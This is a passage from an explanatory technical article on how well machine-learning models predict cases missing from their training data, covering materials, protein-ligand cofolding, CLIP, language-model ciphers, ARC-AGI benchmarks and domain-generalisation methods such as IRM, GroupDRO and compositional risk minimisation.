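| Oxygen | 13 |
| Hydrogen | 13 |

Within a single test, too, the models predicted compounds inside the training region better than those outside it. For the few oxygen compounds inside the region, $R^2$ was above 0.9, while for the rest it was close to zero. Magnesium compounds outside the region had much larger errors than those inside, although the models did well on magnesium overall. However, some materials in dense regions had large errors, and some in sparse regions had small ones.

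Earlier researchers had presented success on structures with five or more elements as an ability that emerges in large models. Li and colleagues regard it as interpolation, because 92 per cent of those structures lie inside the region covered by the training data. ALIGNN's error on these structures was lower than on an ordinary test set.

Whether more training data helped depended on the same distinction. Errors on structures with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but errors on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold when the training set grew from ten thousand to a million structures without hydrogen. The extra data strengthened the model's bias towards overestimating the energies of hydrogen compounds, even as the ordinary test score steadily improved.

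### Proteins and the molecules that bind to them

A drug usually works by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call a small molecule that binds this way a ligand, and its position in the pocket a pose. Cofolding methods such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these methods on Runs N' Poses, a collection of 2,600 protein-ligand complexes released after the cutoff date for the methods' training data.

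A complex released later can still resemble earlier ones. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public test set from this collection, contains 2,073 complexes sorted by how similar their ligands and pockets are to earlier ones. On a similarity scale up to 100, only 331 complexes fall below 40, while 1,169 are at 60 or more. A method that failed on all 76 complexes below 20 would lose less than four percentage points of its overall score.

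Škrinjar and colleagues grouped the complexes by similarity to the training data and found that accuracy fell significantly as similarity decreased. They concluded that the methods largely memorise poses, which limits their use for designing new kinds of drug. According to the abstract on PREreview, a preprint review site, the problem was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in the training data. Accuracy was moderately better for ligands such as cofactors, helper molecules that bind to many different proteins.

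This fits the experiments on held-out combinations. If a ligand always appears with the same pocket, a model cannot learn from the training data which features of the ligand's pose come from the ligand and which from the pocket. Madan and colleagues found a similar benefit when each car appeared from more viewpoints. Still, falling accuracy alone does not prove memorisation, because unusual complexes may be harder for any method to predict. Separating the two explanations would require using the same groups to test a method that did not learn from known complexes.

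### What took the place of the missing data

In all three fields, models did better when the remaining data contained cases governed by the same mechanism:

| Field | Something similar remained | Little or nothing similar remained |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | Strong cyclones in another ocean | No strong tropical cyclones anywhere |
| Materials | Elements with related chemistry; almost identical crystals | Most compounds of hydrogen or oxygen |
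| Proteins | Ligands seen in several pockets; similar complexes | Ligands seen in one pocket; unfamiliar complexes |

Similarity in one obvious feature was a poor guide to whether a model could predict the missing cases. Middle-latitude storms had similar pressures to tropical cyclones but did not help models predict them, while an element missing from the training data could look entirely new and still be easy to predict. The additive and low-rank theorems state in advance which combinations the training data must contain, but no comparable rule showed beforehand that magnesium would be easy to predict and oxygen hard.

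A similarity measure can fill part of this gap, but researchers have to choose it. Li and colleagues' map needs no energies for the new materials, so a developer could use it before any calculation or measurement. However, the map depends on the model's own representation, a compression to two dimensions and a chosen density threshold. A model that wrongly represents a new material as similar to familiar ones could place it in a dense region and still make a wrong prediction about it. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they pick the measure that best separates good predictions from bad ones and then explain the bad ones by their distance from the data. To avoid this, they would have to fix the measure and threshold first, then test them on gaps they did not use to choose them.

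The choice of gap also limits the conclusions. Researchers can delete only what someone has already recorded or calculated, because they need the true values to check the predictions. Predicting a deleted Category 5 storm from storms in another ocean shows that a network can fill that gap. But a storm stronger than any on record might depend on processes that no recorded storm reveals, and deleting known storms cannot test whether a network can predict the effects of those processes.

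## Large pretrained models and whether their training data already covered the test

CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web, recognises fewer than half as many drawings and paintings when trained only on photographs. But it can find a picture of objects that never appeared together in its training data about as well as a picture of a familiar combination. Its success therefore depends both on what its training data cover and on its ability to combine familiar things in new ways. Researchers could find this out because the training data for several versions of CLIP are public. The developers of the leading language models of 2026 do not publish their training data, so it is much harder to tell why those models do well on new tasks.

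### What "zero-shot" means for a pretrained model

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $u(x)$ and one that turns a text $t$ into a list $v(t)$ of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To name the object in a new picture, one writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the answer $c$ whose caption $t_c$ matches best:

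$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\,\cos\big(u(x),v(t_c)\big).$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP gets no labelled examples from the test. But its pretraining data may include thousands of captioned pictures of goldfish. If so, the training data covered goldfish, unlike the blue triangle missing from the grid.

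The simplest explanation of CLIP's success is that its web training data already cover the tests, since many test pictures also come from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, for near-duplicates of test pictures. They found near-duplicates for 3.1 per cent of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, and many other drawings closely resembled pictures in the collection. If most test cases have such close matches in the training data, the ordinary guarantee for cases drawn from the training distribution explains the scores, and the model need not recombine anything.

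The best argument for recombination is the number of possible combinations. A vocabulary of 1,000 objects allows 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Most objects are rare on the web, so even a huge dataset will miss many of these combinations. A model that could handle only the combinations it was trained on would therefore fail on many ordinary photographs.

### How often a concept appears in the pretraining data

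In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test sets and counted how often each occurs in five public training collections. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from text.

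For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f.$$

Each tenfold increase in pictures of a concept thus adds the same number of percentage points, $b$, to accuracy. If $b$ were 10, raising accuracy on a concept from 40 to 70 per cent would take 1,000 times as many pictures of it. The quality of generated pictures rose with frequency along the same kind of line.

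Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training data contain more near-copies of those concepts' test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with concept frequency in the same way. The pattern also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a different mix of concepts.

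More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and ran 40 CLIP models on it. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes. The gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a wormsnake is also hard to tell from other snakes.

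Udandarao and colleagues concluded that CLIP's scores should not be called "zero-shot", since they depend so heavily on training pictures of the tested concepts. Their objection to the label is fair, but they mostly counted single concepts. The study therefore shows how well CLIP learns rare factor values, like the blue circle, but not how well it handles new combinations of common ones.

### Objects that never appeared together

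*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same counting method to find such combinations. Its tests ask CLIP to find the picture that matches a caption, or the reverse. The researchers kept only the test cases whose objects all occurred in the pretraining data but never all together. Between 17 and 44 per cent of the captions met this condition, depending on the training collection.

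CLIP found pictures about as well from these captions as from those with familiar combinations. The gap was slightly larger when it searched for captions, but performance was still high. A search counted as successful if the right answer was among the model's ten best matches.

Wiedemer and colleagues also predicted success on an unseen combination from how often each object occurred by itself. For two objects they used the geometric mean of the two frequencies:

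$$f_{\text{avg}}=\sqrt{f_1f_2}.$$

This choice reflects a simple model in which CLIP must recognise both objects, so its chance of success is the product of its chances on each. The prediction worked for models of different sizes and architectures. The formula also implies that an extra picture helps more if it shows the rarer object, because doubling either frequency multiplies $f_{\text{avg}}$ by the same factor, $\sqrt2$. With 1,000 pictures of otters and a million of dogs, another thousand pictures of otters would help as much as another million of dogs.

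A model that recombines parts has to learn each part first, and it will learn common parts better than rare ones. One would therefore expect the link between frequency and accuracy in the frequency studies whether models recombine parts or their training data already covered the test. In this experiment, none of the tested combinations appeared in the training data, so the frequency of whole combinations cannot explain why some were easier than others.

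However, two features make the test easier. When a caption names three objects, each pair may have appeared together in training even if all three never did. The count also misses any object that a caption leaves out, so some "unseen" combinations may have been visible in training images. For example, a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle with the caption "my dog" counts only as a dog.

Finding the right picture may also require little more than recognising the objects in it. Wiedemer and colleagues describe a search engine that finds every picture containing the first object and then keeps those that also contain the second. It would treat "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" alike. They expect their results to extend to some simple pairings, such as one object and its texture, but warn that matching several objects, each to its own attributes, may be less predictable.

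### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Counting can show only what correlates with success. Mayilvahanan's team instead retrained CLIP after deleting part of its training data. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 35 per cent for drawings with no close match in the training data (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69 per cent for drawings with duplicates there.

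Models trained only on ImageNet's training photographs do badly on drawings. For the 2023 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with 201 million pictures, including those photographs, and removed every picture that was closer to some test drawing than any ImageNet training photograph was. The remaining data were therefore no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet is.

Removing the 8.3 million training pictures that most closely matched the test drawings lowered CLIP's accuracy on the drawings from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. An ImageNet-trained model that did as well on photographs would be expected to score about 14 per cent on the drawings, given the usual relationship between the two scores. CLIP therefore still led such a model by about 30 points without the closest matches. This lead came from some other property of CLIP's larger data set, and the paper suggested that its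 scale and diversity were responsible.

Drawings of other things remained, so a training set without the closest drawings of dogs could still contain drawings of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that CLIP might combine the two to recognise a drawn dog, which would be systematic generalisation with style and object as the factors. They could not confirm this because they had removed drawings by similarity without checking that every drawing of a dog was gone.

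### Removing a whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 web pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. Renditions include drawings, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They trained classifiers on some of these labels and used them to sort about 200 million pictures.

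The sorting showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4 per cent of the earlier experiment's most heavily filtered training set, or more than 11 million pictures. Many test sets were mixed too, so the researchers removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests.

They trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures. The table gives its average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned tests:

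| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| A random sample of web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On the original, mixed tests, the rendition score was 22.0 per cent after training on photographs alone and 40.7 per cent after training on the random sample. The relative loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which is some evidence that more photographs would not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web data creates the illusion of generalising to new kinds of picture.

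That conclusion is right about styles that are missing from the training data altogether. If every rendition is removed, "drawing" becomes a new value of an unordered factor, which is harder to handle than a new pairing of a known style with a known object. The 2023 experiment left plenty of drawings in the data, and CLIP kept most of its accuracy. The two results resemble those for cyclones, where models did much better if the training data still included strong storms from another ocean. The two CLIP experiments are only loosely comparable, because they used different amounts of data and different averages.

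Another of their results supports recombination. They added renditions to training sets with different numbers of photographs, and the models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Learning about objects from photographs evidently helped CLIP recognise them in drawings, once it had seen some drawings.

Even the model trained on photographs did far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. But the researchers set the classifier so that about 98 per cent of the pictures it accepted as photographs were correctly labelled, which means more than a million of the 57 million pictures in the training set may not have been photographs.

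### Ciphers and altered tasks in language models

Researchers who cannot see a language model's training data can still test the model on cases that are more or less likely to appear in that data. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that training language models to predict the next word of internet text would affect their performance even on tasks with exactly one correct answer. They predicted that models would do better when the answer was probable text, and better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

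Decoding a secret message shows why. By Bayes' rule, a model that weighs possible answers should judge them by

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{message})\propto P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so how common each answer is makes no difference. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, it might assign the message three times as high a probability under the right answer as under a wrong one. The right answer then gets a probability of 75 per cent if the two answers are equally common as text, but only 3/13, or 23 per cent, if the wrong one is ten times as common.

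*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51 per cent accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable sequence of words. The drop shows how much GPT-4 relied on familiar text. But the model is unlikely to have memorised the improbable sequences, so the 13 per cent suggests that it could sometimes apply the cipher's rule.

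*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks and on versions with one assumption altered. For instance, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The method of adding and carrying is the same, but examples in base 9 are presumably much rarer in the training data. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study covered 11 altered tasks and three families of models (GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2), and found that the models had some abstract ability to solve tasks but relied heavily on narrow procedures that transfer poorly.

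For most tasks, models that did better on the familiar version also did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the models' reasoning transfers, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. One exception was a test of spatial reasoning, where GPT-4 was the most accurate on the familiar version but lost the most accuracy when the task changed, while PaLM-2 started lower and lost the least.

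A lower score on an altered task does not by itself show that a model was reciting memorised answers on the original. People who have used base 10 all their lives also make mistakes in base 9, even though they understand the rule, because they have to suppress a habit. The drop in score shows that practice with a particular version of a task matters, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model also has a general method.

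These scores describe models from 2023 and should not be used to judge those of 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. If the conjecture was still open, the training data cannot have contained a finished solution, so the model cannot have recited one. Its proof may still combine techniques that mathematicians had used many times.

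### Puzzles that are meant to be new

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that stored knowledge would help little. Each puzzle in the first version shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, linked by a rule such as "remove everything except the largest structure". The solver must apply that rule to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and people usually find it quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition, mentions two people who scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

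Keeping the puzzles private did not fully protect the test. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the same 100 private puzzles were used in four competitions, and that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could fit their programs to the puzzles without seeing them, by keeping whatever changes raised their scores. Some of the puzzles also required little insight. In 2020, the best entry solved only 20 per cent of the private set, but all the entries together solved 49 per cent, using variations on a brute-force search through possible programs.

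A model can also score well by training on puzzles similar to those in the test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore does not require broad ability. On ARC-AGI-2, which has more complex puzzles in the same format, the network solved only about 17 per cent, which suggests that its training did not carry over well to harder combinations of rules.

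Large models later did well on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first and 90.4 per cent on the second. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

### ARC-AGI-3 and its changing scores

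ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule at launch. If a good first-time human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, a completed level earns

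$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

If a model finished every level but took five times as many actions as the human, it would score only 4 per cent. A model can therefore score near zero by taking many more actions than the human, as well as by failing to finish levels.

| Model | Score under ARC Prize's standard conditions (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.50 |
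| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 |

The launch figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder had first reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the score for Opus 4.8, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the last figure.

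Part of the difficulty came from how ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, connected the models to the games. Its standard software, or harness, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9 per cent. At the lowest reasoning effort above none, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the second.

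The model and its training data were the same in both tests, so the difference comes from what Astra could retain during a game. Limited memory may also explain some of the earlier low scores. OpenAI reported 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with similar settings, compared with the official score of 7.8 per cent. The two figures may come from different sets of games, since OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8.

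Chollet accepts such settings as general-purpose features that every customer can use, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects because such harnesses can raise a model's score on familiar games without helping it on new ones. In an experiment with Duke University, people built a harness by hand using their knowledge of one game. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

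### If developers train on similar games

A developer can prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the private games. The format and a set of demonstration games are public, so the developer could write thousands of similar games and reward a model for solving them. The test's designers tried to limit the benefit by making the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's scores come from one group of private games, the semi-private set. This set carries a small risk of leaking because ARC Prize uses it to test models that run on their developers' computers.

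A private game that differs from the public games may still resemble something in a model's training data. It may be new as a whole but consist of familiar mechanics, such as moving past guards or changing the length of a bar. If the model has trained on those mechanics only separately, the game is a held-out combination, but if it has trained on them together in another game, the new one may differ in little more than appearance. Lake and Baroni's puzzles in invented languages raised the same difficulty.

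Some evidence suggests that Opus 5 benefited from such practice. Anthropic developed it after the format became public, and ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a far smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre. The Decoder notes that his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

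Witness compares familiar and unfamiliar combinations of rules, which makes it one of the closest counterparts in 2026 to Wu and colleagues' altered tasks. But it is a single benchmark, and the result for one game could be due to chance.

Even if Astra had practised on similar games, its result would not be trivial, because a model cannot store the solution to a game it has never seen and must work out at least some of the rules while playing. ARC Prize found that Astra kept track of objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of small games as it plays them. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of task, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games the model had already played. ARC Prize points out that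 the games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### When the training data are secret

The studies of CLIP could separate coverage from recombination because researchers could count the relevant training examples, delete them and retrain the model. Outsiders cannot do this for Opus 5 or Astra. They do not know exactly which web text the models were trained on, or whether the developers also wrote artificial examples, paid people to solve similar puzzles and explain their steps, or used reinforcement learning on undisclosed tasks.

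Without this information, a correct answer to a supposedly new question has at least two explanations. The model may have recombined what it learned, or its training data may have included a case so similar that little recombination was needed. A wrong answer may mean that the model cannot recombine two skills, or only that it never learned one of them. Wiedemer and colleagues could rule out the second possibility for CLIP by requiring that each object had appeared in the pretraining data.

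Researchers can only infer whether results from public data also hold for closed models. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on unpublished collections also did worse on concepts that are rare in public data, which suggests that the unpublished collections have similar gaps. But they could not count how often each concept occurs in those collections.

New and private test questions prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, provided that the questions do not leak. Developers can still train on the same kind of question, and outsiders cannot measure how closely the training data resembled the test unless the developer publishes that data. Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as the same kind of question. For pictures, separating photographs from drawings took a written guide, 31,000 hand-labelled examples and a trained classifier. That distinction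 is much easier to see than the one between a new puzzle and a familiar one.

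## Training methods compared with empirical risk minimisation

No general-purpose training method has consistently beaten well-tuned ERM on the standard tests of robustness to new conditions. But those tests mostly use new kinds of images and seldom hold out a combination of familiar factors. When researchers remove every example of a combination from the training data, a method that assumes a particular way for factors to combine can do much better than ERM.

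### DomainBed: nine methods under equal conditions

Scans from one hospital, or pictures in one style, form a domain. Domain generalisation methods train a model on several domains with the aim of predicting well in a domain left out of training. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty such methods, but had tuned and tested them in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a program that runs every method under the same conditions.

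The first release compared nine methods, including ERM, on seven image data sets. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone then has to choose among the 20 settings, and no choice is neutral when the test domain is unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

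- the best accuracy on spare pictures from the training domains
- the best accuracy when each training domain in turn is left out
- the best accuracy on spare pictures from the test domain, which they regard as useful for analysis but not as a valid benchmark

The table gives average percentage accuracy on the held-out domains for five of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD train a network to represent all training domains in a similar way.

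| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving a domain out | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group reweighting | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three. On PACS, ERM scored 85.7 per cent, above the previous best of 84.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did well because they used a larger network, tuned it carefully and added altered copies of the training pictures. They acknowledged that other methods might improve with the same changes. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which describes DomainBed as a comparison of 14 methods, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing.

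A held-out domain such as sketches is a new style, as in the CLIP experiment without drawings, rather than a new combination of familiar factors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network that has seen only photographs should recognise cartoons. ERM's strong results on such domains are therefore weak evidence about how well it handles new combinations such as blue triangles.

### Invariant risk minimisation

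Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. It looks for a representation $\phi$ of the input for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training domain $d$ at once:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{for every } d.$$

In Colored MNIST, for example, a DomainBed data set of coloured handwritten digits, colour goes with the correct label 90 per cent of the time in one domain and 80 per cent in another, but only 10 per cent in a third, where the relationship is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods do well in the first two domains and poorly in the third. Suppose that a digit's shape gives the right label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. A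 classifier trained with ERM on the first two domains will rely on colour, which is right 85 per cent of the time on average in those domains but 10 per cent of the time in the third. Under IRM, using colour is a problem because the best weight to give it differs between the first two domains. Without colour, the same classifier is best in both.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2 per cent across the three domains of this data set and ERM 58.5. When they used data from the training domains instead, IRM averaged 51.8 and ERM 52.0. The advantage vanished because settings that let the model keep using colour score higher on pictures from the training domains, by 85 per cent to 75 in the example. More training data can also shrink the advantage. In another version of Colored MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*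 (2026) found IRM ahead of ERM by 72 per cent to 69 with 500 training pictures, but only by 91 to 90 with 2,000.

IRM is less effective if the training domains are too alike. If colour were 90 per cent reliable in both, the data would contain no evidence against using it. IRM also cannot distinguish between functions that fit perfectly. A function with no errors in any training domain is the best possible in each of them, so all 81 functions in the grid of shapes and colours meet IRM's condition.

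### Group reweighting

Group reweighting deals with combinations that are rare in the training data. The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), minimises the error of whichever group $g$ the model handles worst:

$$\min_f\max_g R_g(f).$$

The Waterbirds data set has four groups, which pair waterbirds or landbirds with land or water backgrounds. ERM can reach a low average error on it while getting many of the rarer pairings wrong. GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the group it does worst on. Mahajan and colleagues report that when the training data included all four groups, GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from ERM's 62.3 per cent to 87.3 per cent. When they removed one group from training, GroupDRO had no examples of that group to reweight, and it scored 42.3 per cent against ERM's 43.0 per cent.

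GroupDRO also requires a group label for every training example, and it can perform worse than ERM. On MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 57.0 per cent with every group present, against 68.0 for ERM. If a flexible network fits every training example, the training error is close to zero in every group, which leaves little error to reweight.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the shifts that hurt ERM

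IRM and GroupDRO are meant for data in which the relation between a misleading cue, such as colour, and the answer changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this correlation shift and separates it from diversity shift, in which the test inputs come from a region that the training data don't cover. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted that in six of DomainBed's seven data sets, the domain changes the pictures but probably not how they relate to the labels. If so, methods like IRM had little chance to help on DomainBed.

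Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Relying on a misleading cue improves a model's accuracy on the training distribution but reduces it wherever the cue reverses. If a benchmark contains harmful correlation shifts, then across many models, accuracy on the training distribution should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted data. Most popular benchmarks do show such a correlation, so the researchers consider them unsuitable for measuring whether removing misleading cues helps.

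Average accuracy over a test set may hide examples on which better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several hundred to several thousand models on each benchmark and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. In Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, the correlation between these two accuracies was 0.89 over the full test set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. Bobcats in this subset tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures show them centred and in daylight.

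Such subsets made up about three-quarters of a set of chest X-rays and a quarter of Terra Incognita, but only 6 per cent of PACS. The search picked examples because they gave a negative correlation, which limits how much their existence proves, but the pattern also held for models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was weak on the examples misclassified most often. In the published version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues say only that the familiar positive correlation "can be" a product of mixing different kinds of example. A negative correlation shows that better performance on the training distribution fails to carry over, but it doesn't show whether IRM would beat ERM on those pictures.

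### Compositional risk minimisation: the assumption

The usual versions of Waterbirds and similar benchmarks for group reweighting include every group in training, so they test rare combinations rather than held-out ones. Mahajan and colleagues removed whole groups from training to test compositional risk minimisation (CRM), a method they designed for held-out combinations.

Suppose the training data contain no waterbirds on land. A classifier that learns by ERM to name both bird and background will give that pair a probability of zero. CRM adds an assumption about how the attributes $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ produce a picture $x$, which Mahajan and colleagues call an additive energy distribution:

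$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i(x,z_i)\Big).$$

The energy $E_i(x,z_i)$ measures how badly the picture fits one attribute value, and $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential turns the sum of energies into a product, so a picture is probable only if it fits every attribute. The energies can have almost any form, so the two attributes can affect the same pixels. An additive decoder allows this only if the attributes' contributions are summed. The assumption rules out effects that occur only when two particular attribute values are combined.

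For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as the symptom in the earlier drug example, the assumption means that effects add on the scale of log odds, where the odds of a risk $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. With risks of 2 per cent on neither drug, 3 per cent on the first and 6 per cent on the second, the odds on both drugs would be

$$\frac{(0.03/0.97)\times(0.06/0.94)}{0.02/0.98}\approx0.097,$$

which is a risk of 8.8 per cent, compared with 7 from adding the risks and 9 from multiplying them.

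### How CRM trains and corrects a classifier

Training begins with ordinary ERM. The classifier gives each group $z$ in the training data the score

$$-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)+\log\hat p(z)-B(z),$$

where $\hat p(z)$ is the group's share of the training data and $B(z)$ is a learned offset. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The correction comes afterwards and needs no new data. CRM replaces the training shares with those expected in use, or with equal shares if nobody knows them. It also has to find an offset for the missing group. The offset stands for $\log Z(z)$, and $Z(z)$ is a total over all possible pictures. CRM estimates that total from the $n$ training pictures, dividing each one's contribution by how probable such a picture was in training:

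$$B^*(z)=\log\frac1n\sum_{x}\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)\big)}{\sum_{z'}\exp\big(-\sum_i E_i(x,z'_i)+\log\hat p(z')-B(z')\big)}.$$

The inner sum in the denominator runs over the groups in the training data. As with reweighting for a changed mix of cases, the estimate will be noisy if only a few training pictures resemble the missing group.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the result with four overlapping clouds of points centred on the corners of a square. The training data leave out one cloud. A classifier trained in the usual way divides the plane into three regions and assigns every point in the fourth cloud to one of them. CRM uses the other three clouds to locate the fourth and gives it its own region.

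### Which combinations the theorem covers

The theorem covers any group that one can write as a weighted sum of training groups, with weights that add up to 1. For the missing birds,

$$(\text{waterbird, land})=(\text{landbird, land})-(\text{landbird, water})+(\text{waterbird, water}).$$

Here each group is a list of zeros and ones that marks its attribute values. With two attributes, this condition is the same as the earlier dots-and-lines test for additive functions. Mahajan and colleagues also proved that the guarantee cannot extend further.

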